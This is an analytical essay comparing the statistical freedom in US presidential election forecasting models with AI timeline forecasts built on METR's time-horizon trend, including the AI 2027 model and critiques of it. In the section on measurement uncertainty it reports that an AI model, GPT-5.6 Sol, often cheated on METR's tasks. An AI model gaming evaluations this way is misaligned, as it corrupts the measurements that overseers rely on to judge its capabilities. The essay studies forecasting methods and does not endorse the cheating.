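In 2000, seven political scientists or teams presented model forecasts around Labor Day, and all of them overestimated the vote for Al Gore, the vice president. They predicted that he would win comfortably more than half of the two-party vote, but he received 50.3 percent and lost the Electoral College. The table gives Campbell's figures.

| Forecaster | Past elections used | Forecast for Gore (%) | Miss (points) |
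|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell | 13 | 52.8 | 2.5 |
| Abramowitz | 13 | 53.2 | 2.9 |
| Norpoth | 21 | 55.0 | 4.7 |
| Wlezien and Erikson | 12 | 55.2 | 4.9 |
| Lewis-Beck and Tien | 12 | 55.4 | 5.1 |
| Holbrook | 13 | 60.3 | 10.0 |
| Lockerbie | 11 | 60.3 | 10.0 |

The modelers offered many explanations. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Flaw in the Anointment*, Alan Abramowitz blamed "Clinton fatigue" after the president's scandals, and calculated that the Green candidate Ralph Nader had reduced Gore's vote by a percentage point. Thomas Holbrook thought voters had given the economy less weight than usual. Campbell blamed Gore for not campaigning on the economy, and noted that economic growth had slowed from 5.6 percent in the second quarter to 2.2 percent in the third, too late for the forecasts to include.

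Campbell suggested that voters give a vice president less credit for good times than they would give the president. In his data, the correlation between second-quarter growth and the vote was 0.69 in elections with a sitting president on the ballot, compared with 0.23 in the four without one. Four elections are too few for the 0.23 to mean much. One of the four, 1988, also counts against the idea, because another vice president ran to succeed a popular president that year and the models did reasonably well.

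With about a dozen elections, any of these explanations could become a new predictor that fits 2000 and happens not to worsen the fit to the other elections. Fiorina, Abrams and Pope (2003), in *The 2000 U.S. Presidential Election*, looked for better evidence in surveys of individual voters. They found that Gore received unusually little credit for the administration's performance, and that Clinton's personal reputation and Gore's move to the left also hurt him. Gore's own personality, which many commentators had blamed, made little difference. Surveys like these are a better way to explain an election, but a modeler can't use them to predict how much credit the next vice president will get.

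The modelers also argued that one miss doesn't refute a model. Campbell (2001), in *Taking Stock of the Forecasts of the 2000 Presidential Election*, conceded that the election had gone badly for the models but called it "only one case". Lewis-Beck and Tien (2004), in *Jobs and the Job of President*, wrote "We were wrong" but rejected calls to discard the models, arguing that no model will ever be perfect.

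This is a good defense of Campbell's own model, which had missed by more than 2.5 points in three of the previous 13 elections when he held each one out, but not of the two models that missed by 10 points. All seven models missed on the same side, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because six of them relied on the economy and so were likely to go wrong together. For the same reason, their agreement before the election should not have reassured anyone.

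Fundamentals models did not do much better over several elections. In a 2012 article that The American Prospect quoted, Nate Silver found no relationship over 16 years between the vote these models forecast for the president's party and the vote it received. Some forecasters had claimed that their models explained as much as 90 percent of past results. Later in 2012, only seven of the twelve regression models that Linzer discusses predicted Barack Obama's reelection. But the average of many fundamentals forecasts did far better from 2008 to 2020.

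### What revision does to the next test

When forecasters revise an equation after a miss, the missed election becomes part of the data behind the equation and can no longer be used to test it. Revising is still sensible, because the miss contains information, but the new version has no true out-of-sample record and gets only one new result every four years.

Revision also makes the models in use look better than they are. If modelers keep an equation after a good forecast and change it after a bad one, even a poor equation in current use will have no recent bad miss on its record. Abandoning models that fail has the same effect.

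The Washington Examiner's *Picking a Winner, After the Fact*, published before the 2000 election, gives several examples. In 1992 the Washington Post reported that Michael Lewis-Beck's model had picked the winner in 10 of the last 11 elections. The model had been fitted to those elections after they happened, and it wrongly forecast a Bush victory in 1992. Lewis-Beck and his coauthors used a different model in each of the 1988, 1992 and 1996 elections. By the spring of 2000, Holbrook's model and Christopher Wlezien's had each correctly predicted just one election in advance.

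In *Accuracy gains from conservative forecasting*, Graefe, Green and Armstrong (2019) examined 19 election models from ten countries and report that most such models have changed at least once, usually after a poor forecast. They also cite research showing that accuracy drops substantially on elections the modeler could not have seen when building the model.

### How wide the intervals should have been

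A forecast with a wide enough margin of error can include a result far from its central estimate, but most of the early modelers published only a single number. The American Prospect calculated margins for the 1992 forecasts of 5 points either way for Abramowitz's model and 8 for Fair's. Fair's range would have been 47.7 to 63.7 percent, and Bush's 46.5 percent fell below it. These margins also left out the chance that the modelers had picked the wrong equation.

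Lauderdale and Linzer (2015), in *Under-performing, over-performing, or just performing*, identified three sources of uncertainty that fundamentals forecasts generally ignored:

- **The coefficients.** Estimates from a dozen or so elections are rough, and a slightly different history would have produced different ones.
- **The choice of equation.** Other reasonable sets of predictors give other forecasts.
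- **The Electoral College.** Even an accurate forecast of the national vote leaves doubt about who becomes president, as Gore discovered.

They built a model that forecasts each state and allows for all three, then applied it to the elections from 1952 to 2012. They concluded that, with predictors of typical strength, a 95 percent interval should extend about 7 points either way for the national vote and about 10 for a state.

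An interval of 7 points either way is 14 points wide, while the share won by the president's party from 1948 to 2000 spanned only about 17 points, from 44.6 to 61.8 percent. The fundamentals therefore rule out little. Intervals this wide would have included Gore's result for five of the seven forecasts in 2000, but not for Holbrook's or Lockerbie's. The interval around Fair's 1992 forecast would also have missed the result.

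Wider intervals also change the stated chance of winning. Suppose a model predicts 47 percent of the vote for the president's party. If its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the party has about a 10 percent chance of winning the popular vote. If the 95 percent interval instead extends 7 points either way, the standard deviation is about 3.6 points and the chance is 20 percent. In 2012, two of the twelve models gave Obama only a 10 or 11 percent chance, and Linzer thinks such low figures badly understated the uncertainty.

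### Fewer predictors and fixed coefficients

The simplest remedy for overfitting is to use fewer predictors. Campbell's model has two, and the median model in the study by Graefe and colleagues has three for 16 elections. But a very simple equation may leave out something important. *Forecasting Japanese elections* (2026) describes this dilemma in Japan, which had held only 28 lower-house elections since the Second World War. Simple linear models tend to miss real patterns there, and more flexible ones tend to overfit.

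Another remedy is to take the coefficients from theory instead of estimating them. Theory rarely gives exact numbers, but it usually gives a direction, such as that growth helps the president's party. A modeler can convert every predictor to the same scale, reverse the ones that hurt the party, add them all up, and estimate a single coefficient for the total:

Vote = a + b × (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N)

This equation has only two numbers to estimate, a and b, however many predictors go into it. Graefe and colleagues used it to combine all 24 predictors from eight US models. When they held out each election in turn, the error was 43 percent lower than the original models' error. Some of the gain must come from pooling the information in eight models, but an ordinary regression could not have used that information, because 24 coefficients and a constant would fit any 25 elections perfectly.

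Some predictors matter more than others, so equal weights are inaccurate. They work because weights estimated from scarce data can be even less accurate. Graefe and colleagues cite a comparison in which regression did worse than equal weights when there were fewer than 100 observations per predictor, and the election models in their study had a median of five.

### Shrinkage and the elastic net

Shrinkage is a compromise between estimating the coefficients freely and fixing them in advance. The modeler estimates them from the data but pulls them toward zero, assuming that some of their apparent strength is luck. The crudest version multiplies every coefficient by the same number, such as 0.9. Graefe and colleagues found that this reduced the error by only 2 percent on average, and that stronger shrinkage of this kind generally made the forecasts worse. Moving the coefficients toward one another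 worked better, reducing the error by 2 to 8 percent on average.

The elastic net is a more selective method. An ordinary regression minimizes the squared misses alone, while the elastic net adds a penalty for large coefficients. In one common form, it minimizes

average squared miss + λ₁ × (sum of the coefficients' sizes) + λ₂ × (sum of their squares)

The size of a coefficient is its value without any minus sign. The modeler sets λ₁ and λ₂, which control the strength of the penalty. If both are zero, the result is an ordinary regression. With only the λ₁ term, the method is called the lasso, and with only the λ₂ term it is called ridge regression.

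For example, suppose two uncorrelated predictors are on the same scale, and an ordinary regression gives them coefficients of 3 and 0.4. Let λ₁ be 1 and λ₂ be 0.25. The lasso subtracts half of λ₁ from each coefficient and sets any coefficient smaller than that amount to zero. Ridge regression divides each coefficient by 1 + λ₂. The elastic net does both.

| Method | Strong predictor | Weak predictor |
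|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Ridge regression | 2.4 | 0.32 |
| Lasso | 2.5 | 0 |
| Elastic net | 2.0 | 0 |

The elastic net has removed the weak predictor and reduced the strong one by a third. The equation now fits the past less closely but depends less on chance features of particular elections. If the penalty is too strong, it will also remove real effects. *A primer on data-driven modeling of complex social systems* (Volkening, 2022) explains that The Economist's team tried a range of values for λ₁ and λ₂ in 2020, testing them by leaving out one election at a time.

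*Innovations in poll aggregation and election forecasting* (Morris, 2020) describes the resulting fundamentals model, which used the 18 elections from 1948 to 2016. The team combined eight economic measures into one index of growth, which avoided estimating eight separate coefficients. The main predictors were this index and presidential approval. The effect of growth depended on whether the president was running and on the share of swing voters in the electorate. The model's typical error was 2.6 points.

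The modelers still had to make some choices before fitting the elastic net, such as letting polarization change the effect of growth. The elastic net also pulls the forecast toward the average result over all the elections in the data, which may be the wrong value. The day after the 2020 election, early counts put Joe Biden's share at about 51.6 percent, near the bottom of the 95 percent interval for The Economist's full forecast, which also used polls. *Post election post* (2020) suggested that the fundamentals forecast should have stayed closer to recent national elections, in which Democrats had won 51 to 52 percent of the two-party vote. That would mean trusting a handful of recent elections over the longer record, and 18 elections are too few to show whether that is right.

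## How much freedom do AI timeline models have to fit a short trend?

The best-known AI timeline models use an even shorter record than election models do. They start from METR's time horizons, which the AI Futures Project called "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. In January 2026, the trend was based on eleven state-of-the-art models, with older estimates used for the years before 2023. To extend that trend to a superhuman AI, a forecaster has to decide which models to include, what curve to fit to them and how far the curve must go.

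### How METR measures a time horizon

Until November 2026, METR used a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result. METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. It uses estimates where it has no reliable times, which is common for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

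An AI model attempts every task six times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, which gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (L/H)^b)

L is the time the task takes a human, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. The same curve also gives an 80 percent horizon, which is roughly four to ten times shorter for recent models, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

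A model with a two-hour horizon can be reliable on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling has the same height, against the model's release date. It then fits a straight line, and the slope gives the doubling time.

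### How firm the trend is

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the trend with more tasks. The table shows how much the doubling time depends on the trend line's starting year. The last column gives one year's growth at the newer rate.

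| Trend line starts in | Doubling time, older tasks (days) | Doubling time, newer tasks (days) | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 196 | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17 times |

In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes on the newer tasks. Extending the three trends from there gives horizons of about 19, 37 or 93 hours a year later.

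The choice of tasks also affects the slope of the trend. With the newer set, METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, which made the line steeper even though the models were the same.

METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. METR's October data file, based on the older tasks, gave a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, or a little over four months, with a 95 percent interval of 104 to 158 days.

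The level of the horizon is much less certain than its growth rate. METR estimated a horizon of about 17 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, when only five of METR's tasks took 16 hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it often cheated. METR (2026) calculated a horizon of 11.3 hours if attempts with cheating count as failures, 71 hours if they are discarded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considered none of the three figures robust. The lowest and highest differ by more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate.

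In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the human times, which METR treats as exact. Allowing for failed attempts and guesswork changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that affects all tasks alike shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. METR may also have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule this out.

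The trend line could also be steep in places because of how the tasks are spaced in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes. A trend line that starts in 2024 therefore begins in the range where horizons are easier to raise, and some of its extra steepness may come from the tasks.

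### The April 2025 model

Lifland and Jurkovic built their timelines model to accompany AI 2027, the scenario that Lifland and Kokotajlo later graded. The model forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. A company could use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

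The first of the model's two methods extends METR's trend. Lifland used these inputs:

| Input | Median (80 percent range) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Present 80 percent horizon | 15 minutes (no range) | METR's measurement |
| Present doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | Judgment, from trends of 2.5 to 7 months |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | Judgment |
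| Shape of the curve | 45% constant doubling time, 45% shrinking, 10% lengthening | Judgment |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | Price trends, adjusted by judgment |
| Companies' lead over their public models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | Mostly judgment |

A computer draws a value for each uncertain input, calculates when the horizon would be long enough, and repeats this many times. The calculation includes faster progress over time, because better AI would help with the research. Nikola Jurkovic used similar inputs but thought a horizon of 1.5 months would be enough.

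The second method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a maximum score of around 2 and fitted a logistic curve to the best scores so far on five of the seven tasks. The curve reached 1.5, about the level of the best humans, in 2026. They reported that raising or lowering the assumed maximum by 0.25 moved that date by about half a year.

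They then estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, it would take to get from that score to a superhuman coder. They listed seven gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without feedback. They had fairly good data on two of these, longer tasks and lower cost. For the other five, Lifland's medians add up to about 18 months, and those of the professional forecasters they consulted add up to about 48. Medians don't add exactly, but the difference is still around two and a half years of progress, and there is very little data to settle it.

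### The shape of the curve

With a constant doubling time of T months, n doublings take n × T months. This is exponential growth. Lifland and Jurkovic also considered "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If each doubling is shorter by a share a, then n doublings take

T × (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a

If the first doubling takes seven months, two doublings take 14 months on the exponential curve and 13.3 months on the curve with shrinking doubling times. That difference is too small to detect, because METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon alone ran from 170 to 729 minutes, or about two doublings. But ten doublings take 70 months on the first curve and only about 46 on the second.

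A longer record helps somewhat. METR compared curves on its data from 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which grows faster than exponentially and becomes infinite at a finite date. Since then, the trend has continued at its faster recent rate. The curve may be bending upward, or progress may have sped up once, around 2024, and then held steady at the new rate.

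The next table shows how much these choices matter. It starts from an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, counts 2,000 working hours a year, and leaves out the time needed for AI to become cheaper and any help from AI itself. The two doubling times are METR's estimates for 2019–2025 and for the period since 2024.

| First doubling | Later doublings | Months to a 1.5-month horizon | Months to a 10-year horizon |
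|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Same length | 70 | 114 |
| 7 months | Each 10% shorter | 46 | 57 |
| 3.5 months | Same length | 35 | 57 |
| 3.5 months | Each 10% shorter | 23 | 29 |

The eight dates range from February 2027 to September 2034. A reasonable person could have defended any of them with the evidence available in March 2025.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long attack on the model's structure. Much of it is about the curve in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. titotal points out that this curve becomes infinite after T/a months, where T is the first doubling time in months and a is the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks. With the model's median inputs, that is 45 months, or around the end of 2028. For 2030, the formula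 gives a horizon with an imaginary part.

As titotal accepts, a curve that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a few years. But the date of this curve's breakdown doesn't depend on the present horizon or on the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's median date was still 2035, with the most likely date in mid-2026. The change adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each but add less than a year and a half when doubling times shrink as the model assumes.

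So the shrinking curve makes the forecast insensitive to the quantity METR measures and less sensitive to the required horizon, on which the two forecasters disagreed most. In the table above, raising the required horizon from 1.5 months to 10 years adds 44 months to the slower exponential forecast but only about 12 months to the corresponding shrinking-curve forecast.

The forecast is very sensitive to the assumption that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The original model treated that figure as exact, and titotal found no justification for it. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, Lifland's 10-year horizon is about 37 months away at 10 percent, 51 months at 5 percent, and 28 months at 15 percent.

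The forecasters had given several reasons for expecting faster-than-exponential growth, and titotal disputed them in turn:

- **Shorter release delays.** Companies now seem to release models sooner after training them. But this would make recent progress look faster than it really was, so it is a reason to expect slower growth. Lifland agreed to remove this argument.
- **Easier steps at long lengths.** For people, going from one-month to two-month projects may be a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day projects. The 10 percent rule implies that it takes about 60 percent as long. titotal doubted this, especially for AI models, because they learn from examples and there are many more examples of short tasks.
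- **Recent acceleration.** Horizons had grown faster since 2024, but a one-time gain from new training methods would explain this equally well.

titotal also objected that the forecasters had done little to test the model against evidence, and that parts of the write-up misdescribed the code. One such mismatch had a large effect. The model assumes that AI speeds up research more and more as it approaches the superhuman coder. Suppose the speedup is 1.1 now and 8.5 at the milestone. The forecasters meant the part above 1 to grow by a constant factor, which gives a speedup of 1.87 at the halfway point. As Lifland and Jurkovic later explained, the code applied the constant factor to the whole speedup and gave 3.06. The error made the median date about nine months too early.

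### What the forecasters conceded and defended

The forecasters paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. In a longer reply late in 2025, they said that fixing all the problems the two had raised, along with some smaller ones, moved Lifland's median on the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent. They considered corrections of this size normal in a young field.

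They also agreed that many different curves fit the past horizons, and that the model had matched the past badly, which they blamed largely on the coding error. After they fixed it, the shrinking curve matched past horizons much better, while the exponential matched them worse. They called this luck, since they hadn't run the check before publishing.

They defended the shrinking curve itself and said they should have given it more than 45 percent. Their main argument was that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing power, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. They added that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at these should get better at many long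 tasks at once.

The argument from infinity is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upward eventually. But it is consistent with a curve that becomes infinite in 2029, one that becomes infinite in 2060, and one that stays exponential for another ten doublings before bending. It doesn't support the 10 percent figure, which is what changes the forecast.

The forecasters defended using such a model on the grounds that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That seems like a good reason to build the model, but it doesn't show that the dates are any more reliable than the judgments behind them. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic wrote in a note added to the original forecast that it relied substantially on intuition.

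### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced the April model in December 2025. In the new model, the main milestone is the automated coder, and the time horizon depends on effective compute instead of the date. Effective compute is the computing power used to train an AI system, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The model forecasts how fast effective compute will grow and uses METR's trend to estimate how much an automated coder needs. If companies run short of chips, the time horizon can take more months to double even while each doubling takes less additional compute.

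The required horizon and the shape of the curve still rested on judgment. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported two revisions by Kokotajlo. He shortened the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because of METR's new tasks and new models, which would shorten ten equal doublings by 15 months in total. He also cut the 80 percent horizon that an automated coder needs from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which removes about 1.6 doublings, or another six months. METR's data are direct evidence about the doubling time, but no measurement had shown that a one-year horizon was enough.

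In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in August that the method had "huge weaknesses". They didn't know which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about the curve. They added two other ways of estimating the effective compute required. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other, which they prefer, uses how much AI speeds up programmers.

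The speedup has a more natural endpoint. In the version simple enough to check by hand, raising the speedup at the milestone from 20x to 32x adds only three or four months. The present speedup is much harder to estimate. A METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated 4x on average, which is probably too high. The milestone is 13 months away if the present speedup is 4x, 21 if it is 2x (Kokotajlo's figure), 33 if it is 1.2x, and 44 if it is 1.04x. The newer method has moved much of the uncertainty from the end of the curve to the beginning, where experiments can reduce it.

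The 1.7-fold speedup that led the forecasters to revise their dates in November came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Lifland and colleagues describe it, METR thought that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

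The model's structure also depends on judgment. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that the model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that matches top experts at almost everything as another stage of AI research. People who expect a slower transition argue that AI companies would first have to collect data in other fields. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research can't settle that disagreement.

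### Fitted inputs and judged inputs

Election modelers and AI forecasters have some of the same freedom. Both can choose when their data starts, such as 1948 or 1952 for elections and 2019, 2023 or 2024 for AI trends. They also decide how to treat difficult data, such as wartime elections or cheating by AI models. Fair could choose how to measure growth, and Lifland and Jurkovic could choose among curves. The choice of endpoint in an AI forecast also has a parallel in the dispute over what Lichtman's Keys predicted.

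Lifland and Jurkovic handled this freedom better than many election modelers in one respect, because they kept several curves and gave each a probability. Election modelers usually publish only the equation that fits best. Lifland's 80 percent range for the first method ran from 2025 to 2039, whereas most early election modelers published a single number.

Overfitting in the usual sense is also a smaller danger here. METR's trend line has only two coefficients, a level and a slope, so it can't fit chance variation among eleven models as closely as an equation with five predictors can fit it among twelve elections. The risk comes from how far forecasters extend the line. Economic growth before the next election will probably be within the range seen before past elections. But when Kokotajlo set the required 80 percent horizon at one year, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 70 minutes,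 nearly 11 doublings short. METR's 50 percent horizons had risen by less than eight doublings from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6.

An input set by judgment can't overfit the data, because nobody fitted it to them, but for the same reason the data can't be used to correct it. Revised economic statistics gave Fair reason to doubt his coefficients, but METR's measurements can't test Lifland's required horizon, because they show how fast horizons are growing, not how long they need to be. Lifland's range of 1 month to 1,200 years covers almost 14 doublings, or more than five years of progress at 4.5 months per doubling.

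Outside evidence can sometimes test part of a judgment. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would have to handle six-month projects in real work, and set the equivalent on METR's kind of tasks at 10 years, 20 times as long. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with figures OpenAI and Google had published about work inside the companies. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

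These ratios suggest that Lifland was right to make a large allowance and may have made it too small. However, Naam had to reconstruct the METR figures from a different index of AI capability. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, no fixed allowance will be enough. METR's November update points to a similar gap between tasks a program can check and tasks needing judgment. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

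Inputs set by judgment can also be fitted to some extent, because the people who choose them have seen the trend and can see what date each choice produces. If a date looks wrong to them, they can change an input until it looks right, without recording the alternatives they rejected.

This affects how much weight to give the agreement that Lifland and colleagues reported in August, when time horizons, programmer speedups and revenue all gave similar dates for the automated coder. They found the agreement somewhat encouraging, but the same forecasters chose the uncertain inputs for all three methods, and all three feed into the same model of how effective compute grows. Agreement is limited evidence even when forecasts come from separate teams, as the seven election forecasts of 2000 did.

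## What does a test on past data prove?

New outcomes arrive slowly in both fields, so forecasters rely heavily on pseudo-out-of-sample tests, which withhold some past results from a method and score its predictions of them. Such a test can expose a bad method, as it did when Fair left 1992 out of his revised equation. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a method is good, because its designer has usually seen the withheld results.

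### Two ways to hide an election

The standard procedures are leave-one-out and the rolling test, and a single predictor is enough to show how they work. The thirdwave blog post *Prez Prediction, Past Elections, Leave-One-Out Check* (2015) lists the vote for the president's party in the seventeen elections from 1948 to 2012, along with the president's net approval (the percentage of Americans who approve minus the percentage who disapprove).

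A leave-one-out test of 1980 has three steps:

1. Remove 1980 from the list.
2. Estimate the equation from the other sixteen elections. This gives Vote = 51.05 + 0.154 × Net approval.
3. Put in Jimmy Carter's net approval of −21.7 and compare the forecast with the result. The forecast is 47.7 percent and Carter won 44.7, a miss of 3.0 points.

The tester then puts 1980 back, removes another election and starts again.

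A rolling test predicts each election using only earlier ones. To predict 1980, the tester estimates the equation from the eight elections from 1948 to 1976, which gives a prediction of 47.1 percent. The tester then adds 1980 to the data, re-estimates the equation, predicts 1984, and so on. The table shows both procedures next to a naive forecast, the average vote in all earlier elections.

| Election | Actual vote (%) | Leave-one-out | Rolling | Naive |
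|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 44.7 | 47.7 | 47.1 | 53.3 |
| 1984 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 53.4 | 52.3 |
| 1988 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 1992 | 46.5 | 48.1 | 47.7 | 53.1 |
| 1996 | 54.7 | 53.2 | 53.3 | 52.5 |
| 2000 | 50.3 | 54.2 | 54.1 | 52.7 |
| 2004 | 51.2 | 50.7 | 50.4 | 52.5 |
| 2008 | 46.3 | 44.4 | 44.2 | 52.4 |
| 2012 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Average miss | | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.9 |

For 2012 the two procedures are identical, because the list has no later elections. An equation estimated from all seventeen elections misses these nine by 2.1 points on average, so its fit to the past only slightly overstated its accuracy, because an equation with one predictor has little room to overfit.

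### How hindsight gets in

Leave-one-out testing predicts each election using data from later elections as well as earlier ones. The 1980 forecast in that column depends on results through 2012, so if voters' habits changed in the meantime, the forecast partly reflects habits they formed after 1980. A rolling test avoids this by using only elections before the one being predicted.

Both procedures can use figures that nobody had at the time, because governments revise economic statistics for years. In the data that Campbell used soon after the 2000 election, the economy had grown 5.6 percent in the second quarter of that year. The figure on thirdwave's list is 8 percent, apparently for the same quarter. Campbell (2008), in *Evaluating U.S. presidential election forecasts and forecasting equations*, estimated that each point of growth adds 0.56 points to the vote, so this revision alone would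 raise a forecast of Gore's vote, which was already too high, by 1.3 points. Revised data don't always make a method look more accurate, but a test that uses them scores a forecast that nobody could have made. Campbell avoided the problem where possible by using the figures available in August of each election year.

The most serious leak comes from the choice of equation. The table above has this flaw. Its equation includes net approval because decades of research on these same elections found that it works, and neither procedure can remove that knowledge from the test.

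Campbell's own tests show how the leak arises. To test his idea that voters give a president's would-be successor less credit for the economy, he compared two versions of his equation on the fifteen elections from 1948 to 2004, one giving successors full credit and one giving them half. When he held out each election in turn, the half-credit version reduced the average miss from 1.59 to 1.46 points and the largest from 5.2 to 3.9. He said these differences were too small to be definitive. Holding out 2000 kept its result out of the coefficients used to predict it, but that result was one of the reasons Campbell was testing half credit.

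His real forecasts were less accurate than these tests would suggest. He missed by 2.5 points in 2000 and by a similar amount in 2004, while the full-credit equation missed held-out elections by about 1.6 points on average. Two forecasts are too few to prove anything, but hindsight would produce a gap in this direction.

A predictor that has nothing to do with voting can also pass. If a modeler tries 100 such predictors on 16 elections and keeps the best one, an equation using it will typically have an error about a sixth smaller in a leave-one-out test than a forecast of the average vote. On the next election, it will usually do slightly worse than that forecast. The leave-one-out test excludes each election from the data used to estimate the coefficients for predicting it, but the modeler used all 16 results to pick the predictor.

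### Morton and Campbell

Political scientists have disagreed about whether their models can be tested out of sample. Rebecca Morton noted in 2006 that Fair had tested his equation this way, and wrote that most political science models were less able to be tested because they had so little data. Campbell replied that this was plainly wrong and that most of the equations had been routinely tested out of sample for many years.

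Campbell was right about what forecasters do, but their tests reuse the dozen or so elections that guided their choice of equation, so they don't relieve the shortage Morton described. Campbell nearly conceded this later in the same article, where he accepted that forecasters might adjust their equations to reduce even their out-of-sample errors.

### The econometricians' objection

Some econometricians think holding data out is a poor defense against this kind of searching. Inoue and Kilian (2005), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, argued that researchers can search for an equation that passes a held-out test just as they can search for one that fits the whole sample. Suppose a useless equation has a 5 percent chance of passing. If a modeler tries 36 such equations and the tests are independent, there is an 84 percent chance that at least one will pass. Similar equations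 tend to pass or fail together, which lowers that figure, but a modeler who reports only the best result still has much more than a 5 percent chance of misleading readers.

Inoue and Kilian also argued that held-out tests often miss real effects because they use less of the data. For example, over all seventeen elections, the correlation between net approval and the vote is 0.80. A correlation that strong would arise less than one time in a thousand if the two were unrelated. In the rolling test, the approval equation beats the naive forecast by 1.6 points on average. But that advantage varies so much between elections that one as large would arise by chance about one time in eight, so the rolling test makes strong evidence from the same data look weak. Inoue and Kilian concluded that when a full-sample test finds an effect and a held-out test doesn't, the full-sample test is usually more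 credible.

The economist Francis Diebold made a related argument in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (2015). He and Roberto Mariano had devised the standard test for comparing two sets of forecasts, and they meant it for forecasts that already existed, whatever produced them. Researchers instead used it mostly to compare models, by splitting old data and generating forecasts after the fact. Diebold thought that splitting the data offers little protection against overfitting, and that it is usually better to compare models on the full sample, with a penalty for extra coefficients.

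There are still good reasons to hold data out. Diebold accepted that holding data out shows how models performed in particular periods, such as a recession. Full-sample tests also rely on assumptions, such as a constant relation between growth and the vote, and a rolling test can show that an assumption is false. A penalty for extra coefficients works only if the modeler counts every equation tried, which few do. Fair's revised equation predicted 1992 so badly when that year was held out that no further statistics were needed.

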